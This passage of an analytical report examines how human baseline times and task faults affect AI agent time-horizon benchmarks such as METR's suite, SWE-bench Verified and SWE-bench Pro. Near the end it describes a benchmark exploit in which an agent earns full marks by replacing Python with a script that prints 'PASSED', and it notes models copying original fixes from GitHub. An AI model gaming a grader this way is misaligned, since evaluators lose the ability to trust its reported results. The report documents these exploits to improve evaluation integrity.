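| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 5.7 | 0 |
| Issue 9, first part | 235 min | none | none | none | 0 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min | 1 | 14 | 0.85 |
| Issue 10 | 20 min | none | none | none | 0 |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 19 | 0 |

The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. This range comes from only four tasks, with one contractor time for each, and one contractor worked on a slightly different version of the task. The contractor on issue 8 stopped with a solution that the maintainers would not yet have accepted, so the true ratio for that issue is probably higher.

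Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The geometric mean of the four ratios is about 12, and its 95% range is about 4 to 36 if different people did each task and their times vary as much as the earlier model of programmer speed assumes (σ = 0.78).

Part of the gap, though, comes from a lack of more general knowledge. Some contractors didn't know DVC, a tool the project uses to manage its data, or had to refresh their memory of bootstrapping, a standard statistical method. A contractor new to the codebase who had used both elsewhere would have been faster.

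The four tasks are also too similar in length to show whether low context adds a fixed amount of time or multiplies the time needed. Three of them took maintainers five minutes and the other took 20. The contractors needed between 64 and 93 minutes more than the maintainers on every task, which looks like a fixed addition of about 80 minutes. The first part of issue 9, which took a maintainer almost four hours, would have been a much better test, but METR has no contractor time for it. A contractor would need a little over five hours for that task if low context added 80 minutes, and 47 hours if it multiplied the maintainer's time by 12.

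### Whose time predicts the agents' success

Kwa and colleagues found that the agents did worse than expected from the maintainers' times but about as well as expected from the contractors' times. The table below roughly checks this with the logistic curve, using each model's 50% horizon on METR's own tasks (9, 29 and 39 minutes), setting β to 1, and averaging over the four tasks that have both times.

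| Model | Predicted from maintainers' times | Predicted from contractors' times | Actual average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 10% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 79% | 25% | 36% |
| o1 | 83% | 31% | 43% |

The contractors' times are clearly the better guide, even though the actual scores include partial credit and so slightly overstate the models' performance. The models failed all of about 30 runs on issue 11, which required simple comments in ten files. o1 should have completed a five-minute task easily but failed a 93-minute one more often than not.

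The contractors' times predict the models' average success rate much better than they predict success on single tasks. Their times for the four tasks all fall between 69 and 113 minutes, but o1 nearly always solved two of the tasks and never solved the other two. Results from four tasks and three 2024 models are enough to show that maintainers' times can be badly misleading, but not that contractors' times are accurate.

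### The faster trend on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real issues from public software projects such as Django and Matplotlib, raises the same problem for a larger set of tasks. Contractors sorted its tasks by how long a fix should take: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours. They had to imagine an "engineer who has had a few hours to familiarize themselves with the codebase". This engineer knows the code less well than a long-standing maintainer but better than METR's baseliners, and those first few hours don't count towards the task's length.

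Kwa and colleagues took the geometric mean of each range's ends as the task length. For the easiest tasks, they evidently used one minute as the lower end, which gives 3.9 minutes. They then calculated time horizons for six models in the usual way and found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

Their proposed explanation is that the annotators' times understate how long contractors take, especially on easy tasks. This would make the weaker models' horizons much too short and the stronger models' only slightly too short, so horizons would appear to grow faster than they do.

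As a check, METR timed its own baseliners on six of the tasks. Four tasks from the "under 15 minutes" group took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, with a geometric mean of 33 minutes, about eight times the assumed 3.9. Two tasks from the "one to four hours" group averaged 132 minutes, 10% more than the assumed 120. This pattern would result if lack of context added a mostly fixed amount of time to each task, though the annotators' guesses may also have been wrong for other reasons.

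These figures make it possible to test whether the error is large enough to explain the faster trend. Suppose that contractor time rises as a power of annotated time:

contractor time = c × (annotated time)^k

The annotated times of 3.9 and 120 minutes differ by a factor of 31, while the measured times of 33 and 132 minutes differ by a factor of only 4. So k = log 4 / log 31, or about 0.40. Each doubling on the annotators' scale is then only 0.40 of a doubling in contractor time, and the doubling time rises from 70 days to about 173. The correction also changes each model's horizon:

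| Model | METR's tasks | SWE-bench Verified, annotated times | SWE-bench Verified, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6 min | 0.8 min | 18 min |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 9 min | 1.2 min | 20 min |
| GPT-4o | 9 min | 6 min | 39 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 18 min | 6 min | 39 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 29 min | 17 min | 60 min |
| o1 | 39 min | 51 min | 93 min |

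On the annotated times, o1's horizon is 62 times as long as Claude 3 Opus's. After the correction, it is five times as long, close to the sixfold ratio on METR's tasks. The proposed explanation can therefore account for the whole difference in growth rate.

The size of the correction is very uncertain because it depends mostly on four easy tasks that took between 8 and 84 minutes. The corrected doubling time would be 111 days if contractors typically needed 15 minutes for such tasks, 143 days (the same as METR's figure) if they needed about 25 minutes, and 306 days if they needed an hour.

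Even after the correction, the horizons are two to four times as long as those on METR's tasks, leaving aside any flaws in the benchmark's tasks. This may be because the models saw these public projects in training and so had some of the context that a newcomer lacks. METR's pull-request experiment avoided this by using issues that the models could not have seen.

Neither benchmark gives a firm growth rate for these models. Most of the horizons on METR's tasks are below 30 minutes, where the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to its difficulty for AIs. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that a model needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

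### Developers on their own projects

METR has also studied people with far more context than the engineer the annotators imagined. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in public projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether a developer could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

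In earlier experiments on self-contained tasks, AI tools made people faster, by 56% in one case and 21% in another. One possible explanation is that AI tools are most useful to people who don't know a codebase well, because the tools supply knowledge that a maintainer already has. The trial can't confirm this, because none of its developers worked on an unfamiliar project for comparison.

A follow-up trial suggests that context is less decisive. From August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer AI tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. Those ten took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). They still knew their projects well, so familiarity alone doesn't prevent a speedup. The 47 new developers, some of whose projects were smaller and less mature, took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). If context were the main obstacle to AI tools, one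 would expect the new developers to have the larger speedup.

METR considers these figures unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, probably by more than estimated from the raw data.

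The same reluctance makes high-context baselines hard to collect. An evaluator who wants to know how long maintainers take without AI has to find some who are willing to work that way, and one developer in the follow-up finished none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. In a later pilot, METR gave everyone the same task, which stops people from holding back tasks but also means they no longer work on projects they know.

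### Which time to compare an agent with

The argument for low-context times is that the agent is also new to the project. Like a new contractor, it starts with a task description and unfamiliar code. Comparing it with someone who has worked on the code for years would measure differences in knowledge of the code as well as in ability. The pull-request experiment supports this view, since the contractors' times predicted the agents' results far better than the times of people who already knew the code.

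However, Kwa and colleagues found that the models knew the tools and techniques that puzzled the contractors but struggled with the larger context of a real codebase. If a contractor spends half an hour learning DVC, the task counts as half an hour longer but is no harder for the agent. Low-context times can therefore make agents look more capable than they are.

An employer has a different comparison to make, because the alternative to the agent is usually someone on the staff who knows the code. The employer also has to count the time spent checking the agent's work. In METR's experiment, maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to review a solution. If they redo the work whenever the agent fails, the agent saves staff time only when

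p × m > r

where p is the agent's success rate, m is the maintainer's time for the task and r is the review time. For a five-minute task the agent has to succeed more than 70% of the time, and for a 20-minute task more than 18%. Easy tasks usually take less time to review, which lowers the first figure somewhat. By this standard, an agent that replaces 81 minutes of a contractor's work on issue 1 saves the maintainer a minute and a half at most.

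AI companies have begun to publish figures from their own staff's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers agents that do tasks for its researchers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the share of tasks the agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. Fitting the type of curve METR uses to the two October figures gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours.

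*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal data with horizons extrapolated from METR's results. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real work. The gap is a strong reason not to read a time horizon as hours of an employee's work, but context is unlikely to explain all of it. The largest ratio in the pull-request experiment was only 19, for a five-minute task. The kind of work also matters a great deal, since OpenAI's success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

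Nobody can convert a low-context horizon into a high-context one without knowing how the cost of unfamiliarity changes with task length. Suppose an agent's low-context horizon grows from 90 minutes to eight hours:

| Cost of being new to the project | High-context horizon at the start | High-context horizon at the end | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 80 minutes | 10 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes | 5.3 |
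| Always 12 times the maintainer's time | 7.5 minutes | 40 minutes | 2.4 |

The low-context horizon doubles 2.4 times. If the cost is proportional, the employer sees the same growth rate at a much lower level. If the cost is fixed, the employer sees growth more than twice as fast, and the two horizons end up close together.

Kwa and colleagues expect the distinction to matter less for very long tasks. New employees typically become productive after about a month, so an agent with a horizon of one working month might be able to learn a project as they do and then take on high-context work. The agent would have to retain what it learned between tasks, or it would need to learn the project again for each one.

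## Failed and abandoned attempts

METR calculates task lengths only from successful attempts, and people often fail. Kwa and colleagues count 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, of which 286 (51%) succeeded. An appendix to their paper gives about 460 attempts for HCAST alone, with the same 286 successes, or 62%. The other hundred or so attempts were presumably at RE-Bench tasks, which gave people no target to reach. On the very short SWAA tasks, 236 of 249 attempts succeeded, after METR had dropped the tasks that more than one person failed.

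METR doesn't count failed attempts when it calculates a task's length. If three people give up after six hours each and a fourth succeeds in two, METR records two hours. If nobody succeeds, METR has to estimate the length. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's 2026 suite had no usable human times, in some cases because too few people succeeded.

### Why people failed

Some people ran out of time, since METR paid them for at most eight hours per task. Others lacked the required expertise. Some gave up for reasons METR could not determine, though Kwa and colleagues suggest they were interrupted or bored. The pay scheme also encouraged people to guess quickly or quit early. People can recover from most mistakes in HCAST tasks, but submitting a wrong answer too early can make an attempt fail. Faults in the tasks can also cause failures.

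Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out all these attempts. First, to use them fully, METR would have to estimate how the chance of success on each task rises with the time spent, which would take many more attempts. Second, a substantial fraction of the failures had causes that don't apply to AI models, such as boredom.

### What keeping only the successes does

Slower people are more likely to run out of time or patience, so the people who succeed are faster, on average, than the whole group METR recruited. Using their times therefore underestimates task lengths. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an essay proposing a different way to compare agents with people, concludes that METR's task lengths reflect its top baseliners and understate how long its average baseliner would need.

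The time limit alone can produce a large error. The table below assumes that everyone could finish the task eventually, that METR stops every attempt at eight hours, and that people's times vary as in the earlier model of programmer speed (σ = 0.78).

| True task length | Share of people who finish in time | Length recorded from successes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 96% | 1.9 hours |
| 4 hours | 81% | 3.1 hours |
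| 8 hours | 50% | 4.3 hours |
| 16 hours | 19% | 5.2 hours |
| 32 hours | 4% | 5.9 hours |

The recorded length of a task hardly rises once its true length passes eight hours, so a 32-hour task is recorded as only slightly longer than an eight-hour one. The difference shows up mainly in the share of people who finish, which METR's formula doesn't include.

Baseliners often succeeded less than half the time on the longer tasks, so Kwa and colleagues have less confidence in their estimates of how long those tasks take and warn that the estimates may be too short. The error grows with task length, so it lowers the measured time horizons of the most capable models most, and METR may be underestimating how fast models improve.

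METR thinks baseliners' lack of context probably makes task lengths too long, whereas selection on success makes them too short. These errors don't necessarily cancel on a given task, since lack of context may matter most on short tasks and selection on success matters most on long ones.

### A task contributor's criticism

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* illustrates the effect of the time limit with two hypothetical tasks. The first takes people between one and ten hours and the second between one and 100 hours, with every duration in each range equally likely. If METR stopped attempts at eight hours, 78% of people would finish the first task and 7% would finish the second. But the successful times on both would be spread evenly between one and eight hours, so METR would assign both tasks the same length, about four hours.

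He trusted METR's estimated lengths even less than its measured ones. Nobody had succeeded at his own task under METR's conditions, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester he had recruited. Both he and the tester earned more if the reported hours were higher. He suspected that measured lengths were too short and estimated lengths too long. Because measured lengths tend to belong to easier tasks and estimated lengths to harder ones, these errors would together make progress look faster than it was.

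However, when he removed the estimated tasks, the projected date for AI completing month-long tasks hardly changed. One explanation he offered was that models failed most of those tasks anyway, so their exact lengths made little difference. He warned that this might not hold for later models. By March 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, so errors in the lengths of the longest tasks now matter much more.

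He also repeated the analysis with only the tasks that METR had kept fully private, and initially estimated that AI would not complete month-long tasks until 2039. Two of the paper's authors replied that this left only 32 of the 170 tasks and excluded every model from before 2023, because those models could not do any of the remaining tasks. One of them calculated that this made the uncertainty in the trend almost seven times as large. The contributor had also counted a month as 730 hours instead of 167 working hours. When he restored the SWAA tasks and corrected the length of a month, his estimate changed to mid-2030.

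Neither reply disputed his point about successful attempts, which the paper had already conceded. One author wrote that METR would have liked baselines for every task but had made as few tasks as it could because good ones are expensive. The other said they were more confident that horizons grow exponentially than in the exact doubling time, and least confident that the results would carry over to real software work.

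### Counting the attempts that stopped

An attempt that ends before success is called censored. It still provides some information, because someone who stopped after four hours would have needed more than four. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that uses such data, is common in medicine, where researchers often know only that a patient was still alive when a trial ended.

Suppose four people attempt a task. Two succeed, after 2 and 3 hours, and the other two give up after 4 and 8 hours. METR would take the geometric mean of 2 and 3 and record about 2.4 hours. If the other two were capable of finishing, this is clearly too low, because the geometric mean of all four times would have been about 3.7 hours even if they had finished at the moment they stopped.

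Survival analysis asks which task length makes all four results most likely. For a possible length m, the likelihood is

L(m) = f(2) × f(3) × S(4) × S(8)

where f(t) is the relative probability of finishing at time t and S(t) is the probability of needing longer than t. Both depend on m, and here both come from the same model of programmer speed, known as a lognormal distribution, with σ fixed at 0.78.

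If the median completion time is 2.4 hours, a person has a 26% chance of needing more than four hours and a 6% chance of needing more than eight, so the chance of both stopped attempts is less than 2%. If the median is five hours, those chances rise to 61% and 27%, and the chance of both stopped attempts rises to 17%. The two successes, after only 2 and 3 hours, are less likely with a five-hour median, but the four results together are still about four times as likely as with a median of 2.4 hours. The likelihood is highest at a median of about 5.0 hours, twice the length METR would record. With only four attempts, this estimate is imprecise, and its 95% range is roughly 2 to 12 hours.

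The effect on real horizons is smaller than in this example but still substantial. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. Kwa agrees in METR's January 2026 notes that survival analysis would increase the measured task lengths. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) lists accounting for baseliners' failures as a reasonable change that METR had not yet made because it would require restructuring the model behind the horizons.

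### When the correction is wrong

The correction assumes that everyone who stopped would have finished eventually, which is false for someone who lacks the necessary knowledge. A web developer who has never studied cryptography might work for eight hours on METR's modified MD5 task and never find the right attack. If METR counted that attempt as evidence that the task takes longer than eight hours, it would overestimate the task's length because it had picked the wrong person. An evaluator who wants to know how long a competent professional in the field would take should leave that attempt out.

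The choice of which stopped attempts to count can matter a great deal. In the example with four people, it changes the length by a factor of two:

| Stopped attempts that count | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2.4 hours |
| Only the one that ended at 4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Only the one that ended at 8 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Both | 5.0 hours |

The correction can also be too small. It assumes that a person who quits at four hours is typical of those still working at that point. But people often quit because they can see they are nowhere near a solution, and those people would probably have needed longer than those who kept working.

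METR's argument that people failed for irrelevant reasons is convincing when they lacked expertise, but much weaker when they were bored or interrupted. Someone who gets bored and stops after three hours needed more than three hours, and survival analysis uses that information. Including quick guesses also does little harm. Nearly everyone needs more than ten minutes for a task that takes several hours, so an attempt that ends after ten minutes has almost no effect on the estimate.

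METR could in principle use its recordings of the attempts to sort the failures by cause. Analysts could also use statistical "cure models", named after patients who never relapse, to separately estimate the share of people who would never finish a task and the time the others need. Four attempts are too few to estimate both for a single task, but an analyst could assume that the share depends smoothly on task length and estimate it from the whole suite.

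### Which average to use

Even when no attempts fail, METR has to decide how to average the times. Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicts models' success better than the ordinary mean. If the times are lognormally distributed, the geometric mean also equals the median, the time within which half of people finish.

Kwa estimates that switching to the ordinary mean would raise METR's averages by about 25%. The same lognormal model gives a similar answer. For n successful times, the ordinary mean exceeds the geometric mean by an average factor of

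e^(σ² × (1 − 1/n) / 2)

With σ = 0.78, this factor is 1.16 for two times, 1.22 for three and 1.26 for four. It would approach 1.36 if METR timed very many people. For a task with only one successful time, the two averages are the same.

The ordinary mean is more useful for estimating costs, such as the hours of paid work that 100 such tasks will require, because the slow cases have to be paid for too. The estimate also needs to include time spent on failed attempts. The four people in the earlier example worked for a total of 17 hours and produced two solutions, which is 8.5 hours of paid work per solution. The geometric mean better describes how long a typical successful person takes, which is closer to what METR wants to compare with an agent.

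### The human time horizon

Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for their human baseliners from their success rates, as if they were an AI agent. The result was about 1.5 hours. One would expect about eight, because if a task's length is the time within which half of people finish, then half of the people who have eight hours should succeed on an eight-hour task. o3's time horizon was longer, at 110 minutes, so on this measure the best model had already overtaken skilled professionals.

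METR considers the human horizon artificially low because its pay scheme seemed to cause many of the failures. A baseliner who guesses after ten minutes and moves on to a better-paid task counts as a complete failure, while an agent has no other task to move on to. Early exits therefore distort the human horizon far more than they would a survival analysis.

Using only successful times also lowers the human horizon. In the model with an eight-hour limit, the task that half of people finish in time gets a recorded length of 4.3 hours, so the human horizon would be about 4.3 hours even if everyone who failed had kept working until the limit. The remaining gap, from 4.3 hours to 1.5, must come from other causes, such as people quitting early or lacking the expertise.

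### Comparing agents with people at each length

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that METR should compare an agent's success rate with the human success rate at each task length. METR's fitted curve gives baseliners only a 22% chance of success on 16-hour tasks, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would be far more reliable than the baseliners at that length. The essay proposes a human-relative horizon, which is the task length at which the agent's curve crosses the human curve. The table shows approximate success rates from the fitted curves for METR's baseliners and GPT-5.

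| Task length | Baseliners | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 78% | 90% |
| 1 hour | 57% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 38% | 38% |
| 8 hours | 29% | 26% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 16% |

GPT-5 does better on short tasks and people do better on long ones. If the agent's curve has horizon h and slope β, and the human curve has horizon H and slope B, they cross at

t = (h^β / H^B)^(1/(β − B))

For GPT-5, h is 137 minutes and β is about 0.84. For the baseliners, H is 98 minutes and B is about 0.56. The crossing point is therefore about four and a half hours, twice GPT-5's 50% horizon. Horizons measured by the crossing point doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizons doubled every seven months over the same period.

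The formula breaks down when the two slopes are nearly equal, because β − B is then close to zero. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, but its human-relative horizon is 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The essay warns against taking this number seriously. It also recalculates the horizon for hypothetical better-motivated people who succeed on half of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, and gets 36 minutes. A measure that changes this much with the assumed human success rate can't be used to track progress until the human data improve.

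The human slope is particularly hard to trust. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis that fitted Weibull curves, which treat success as surviving a risk of failure throughout the task. The shape parameter, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, was about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. With these values, if a person and a model both succeeded on half of 90-minute tasks, the person would succeed on about 22% of 12-hour tasks and the model on between 1% and 9%.

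Zhao shows that success curves of this kind can't establish how the risk of failure changes within a task. If some tasks are much riskier than others, the overall curve flattens even when the risk stays constant or rises during every task. The curves therefore don't show that people are better at recovering from mistakes during long projects.

Careless failures on short tasks can flatten a fitted curve. When METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes, the curve became steeper and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Baseliners who dropped easy tasks out of boredom would have flattened the human curve in the same way. To measure how well people do on long tasks, METR would need to pay them to keep working until they succeed or reach the time limit.

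## Human runs as a check that tasks can be done

Some benchmark tasks are impossible because the instructions leave something out or the scorer rejects correct work. An agent's failure on such a task is not evidence about its ability. Human attempts help evaluators find these tasks. If even one person completes a task with only what the agent will have, however long it takes, then the instructions are sufficient, the environment works and the scorer accepts at least one correct answer.

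Kwa and colleagues report that at least one person completed each task in METR's suite. Many of these people were METR's own staff or worked under different conditions, so METR left their times out of the baselines. METR can therefore know that a task is solvable without having a measured length for it.

The check works only if the tester knows no more about the task than the agent does. METR's *Quality Assurance*, a guide for people who write tasks, calls for a tester who didn't write the task, has no special information beyond the prompt, has a few years' experience in the field and works in an environment as close as possible to the agent's. An author's own solution is much weaker evidence that the task can be done. SWE-bench, for example, takes each task's hidden tests from the pull request that fixed the original issue. That fix passes the tests, but this doesn't show that someone who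 had read only the issue could pass them.

The *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) requires developers to show only that a human or a frontier model can complete at least one sample of the evaluation, or one per category. This check would catch a setup that never works, but not a fault in one task among hundreds.

A model's success is also weaker evidence than a person's that a task can be done, because the model may remember the answer or look it up. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One needed a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from Django's release notes. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da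 and colleagues (2026) found that a frontier model had copied the original fixes from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them.

### Faults that an attempt exposes

The table gives examples from reviews by OpenAI and by Dan and colleagues. The reviews cover SWE-bench and its successor SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The scikit-learn example comes from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

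| Fault | Project | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | vuls | The instructions say to use a directory's name, which is "Sample.app", but the test expects "Sample" |
| Hidden requirement | scikit-learn | The issue reports that a setting has no effect, but the test expects a warning with exact wording that developers agreed on elsewhere |
| Scorer rejects valid work | pylint | The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, so a working fix that uses another name fails |
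| Contradiction | webclients | The instructions specify one type of input and the test supplies another |
| Broken environment | teleport | A software component is missing, so the test never runs, and the scorer counts that as a failure |

Environment faults can depend on the machine. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the research group runs only 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, the ones it could validate on its own infrastructure. A successful human run on one system therefore doesn't guarantee that the task works on another.

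### The APEX-Agents baselining study

APEX-Agents is a benchmark of 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Experts wrote each task along with a model answer and a rubric listing the criteria an answer must meet. They also graded the model answer against the rubric, and the tasks went through several rounds of review.

Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Agents*, had experts who had neither written nor reviewed the tasks do 96 of them from scratch. They found and corrected a minor problem with the prompt, rubric or metadata in 10% of these tasks, and applied the same corrections to the rest of the benchmark.

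Repeated review had missed these faults. With a sample of 96 tasks, the 95% range for the underlying rate is about 6% to 18%. If the rate was 10%, the other 384 tasks would have contained about 38 more faults, and the corrections would have removed only those that resembled one already found. The experts may also have added faults when they revised their drafts to make the tasks harder, after seeing what frontier agents produced. Agents reliably fail a task with a faulty rubric, so an author looking for difficult tasks can easily mistake it for a good one.

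The experts had estimated that the 96 tasks people did would take an average of 1.70 hours each, but the actual average was 1.37 hours. They therefore overestimated by 0.33 hours, or 24%. The paper reports an overestimate of 0.45 hours, or 33%, which matches the difference between the actual average and 1.82 hours, the average estimate for the whole benchmark.

### Checking by reading

Evaluators can also look for faults by reading the instructions and tests without attempting the task. To build SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers separately judged how clear each issue was and whether the tests might reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three reported a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the remainder became SWE-bench Verified.

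Despite this strict rule, later audits found many more faulty tests:

| Audit | Tasks | Who judged them | Share with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently | At least six engineers per task | 59.4% |
| Aggarwal and Hu, November 2026 | All 500 Verified tasks | Two AI models | 23%, counting only overly strict tests |
| OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro | All 731 public tasks, with closer review of 286 | AI agents and a researcher; separately, five engineers per task | 27.4% and 34.1% |
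| Aggarwal and Hu, November 2026 | The same 731 tasks | Two AI models | 35%, counting only overly strict tests |
| Dan and colleagues, October 2026 | The same 731 tasks | AI agents and 23 engineers | 66% repaired or removed |

OpenAI's 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed, which are more likely to be faulty than the rest. The 82 faulty tasks are 16% of the whole benchmark, and this is a minimum because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, and in another 18.8% they checked for features missing from the description. For example, one sympy task describes only one of the three problems that the original pull request fixed, but its tests cover all three.

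OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Dan and colleagues' figure is 66%. It falls to 35% without the 223 tasks for which their only specific repair was to the files that control grading, often to stop those files running unrelated tests.

People who only read a task miss overly strict tests because they have to imagine a correct solution that would fail. Someone who solves the task without seeing the original fix may write such a solution. The pylint fault would have shown up as soon as anyone wrote a working fix with a different function name. But a reader can consider several possible solutions in the time it takes to write one.

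Dan and colleagues used both methods. Engineers read the tasks and added missing requirements to the instructions. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the fix, then did the task from the revised instructions. Dan and colleagues released the revision only if this engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) applies a similar principle to SWE-Gym, a set of tasks for training agents. Two AI models look for tests that might reject correct work, but a suspected fault is counted only after the tests reject an actual alternative solution. A model still has to judge whether that alternative is reasonable.

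Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, first checked their models' judgements on tasks that had already been classified through human review or agents' results. The models caught 89% of the tasks with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. The researchers then had a model loosen the tests on flagged tasks and re-graded 2,186 failed solutions, of which 61% passed. Some of those solutions may still have been wrong, because 29% of failed solutions also passed when the researchers forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged.

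### Reading a human failure

A failed attempt may mean that the task is broken, that the tester lacks the right knowledge, or that the task is hard. An evaluator can start by running the reference solution. If it fails, the problem is in the environment or the scorer. If it passes, the evaluator can compare the tester's work with the instructions. Work that follows all the instructions and still fails suggests a hidden requirement or an overly strict scorer. If the work is incomplete, a recording of the attempt may show whether the tester was missing a method that specialists know or was making progress and ran out of time.

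Without this kind of inspection, repeated failures are good evidence of a broken task only when the task is short. The table below assumes that 10% of new tasks are impossible and that people succeed on the others at the rates METR's fitted curve gives for its baseliners (78%, 57% and 22% at the three lengths). It also assumes that one person's failure doesn't make another's more likely.

| Task length | Chance that three people all fail a sound task | Chance the task is impossible after one failure | Chance the task is impossible after three failures |
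|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1% | 34% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 8% | 21% | 58% |
| 16 hours | 47% | 12% | 19% |

An evaluator who deletes every task that three people failed would lose 1% of the sound ten-minute tasks but almost half of the sound 16-hour ones. The deleted tasks would mostly be the hardest of their length. Agents would then do better on the remaining long tasks than on typical work of that length, so their time horizons would be overestimated. The error would be largest for the most capable models, so it would also exaggerate how fast time horizons are growing.

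METR applied a rule of this kind to its shortest tasks, SWAA, and dropped five of 71 candidates. This presumably did little harm, because skilled people rarely fail a task that takes a few seconds. METR kept longer tasks that no baseliner had completed, as long as someone else had completed them.

OpenAI's screening may have removed sound but difficult tasks. About 22% of the 1,699 tasks, or roughly 377, had an estimated length of more than an hour. OpenAI kept as many of these as it could, but only 45 (about 12%) are in SWE-bench Verified, compared with about 37% of the shorter tasks. Longer tasks may have more faults because their tests cover more behaviour, but a cautious reviewer can also find more to object to in them.

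To check whether its screening had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones, OpenAI compared agents' scores within each range of estimated task length. Scores rose within the ranges after the screening, most clearly for shorter tasks, and OpenAI took this as a sign that it had removed impossible tasks. However, removing the hardest solvable tasks from each range would also raise scores.

Leaving impossible tasks in a suite makes time horizons too short. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour (β = 1). If 10% of tasks at every length are impossible, its success rate falls to nine tenths of what it would otherwise be. Its 50% horizon then drops by a fifth, to 3.2 hours, and its 80% horizon drops by half, to 30 minutes.

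### What a success leaves open

Honest testers completing a task isn't evidence that an agent can't cheat on it, because the testers don't try to cheat. In the original SWE-bench Pro setup, the scorer ran on the same system the agent had just used. Dan and colleagues showed that an agent could get full marks by replacing the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED", without editing any of the project's code. They now copy the agent's changes to a clean system and grade them there.

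The scorer may also accept incomplete work. In one SWE-bench Pro task, the tests for a new cache (a store of recently used data) covered only its error handling, so a cache that never stored anything would pass. In *TestJack* (2026), a closer audit of passing solutions rejected 7.6% of them on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-bench Pro and 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, although SWE-Marathon had only 28 passing solutions.

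One success also doesn't show that the scorer would accept other valid solutions. In one Django task, the tester must fix a date-entry form that crashes when someone enters a huge number. Aggarwal and Hu found that the test accepts only a fix that returns the text "0-0-0", which does not appear in the issue. A tester who happened to choose that value would pass, while one who returned the original entry, as the form already does for other invalid dates, would fail. If a scorer accepts a third of valid solutions and three people each write one independently, there is about a 70% chance that at least one passes.

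Adding tests to catch bad solutions can make this problem worse. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews SWE-ABS, a project whose developers wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. They found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the original fix, and had to revise or remove those tests. The revised tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 solutions that had previously passed.

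## Durations that are estimated instead of measured

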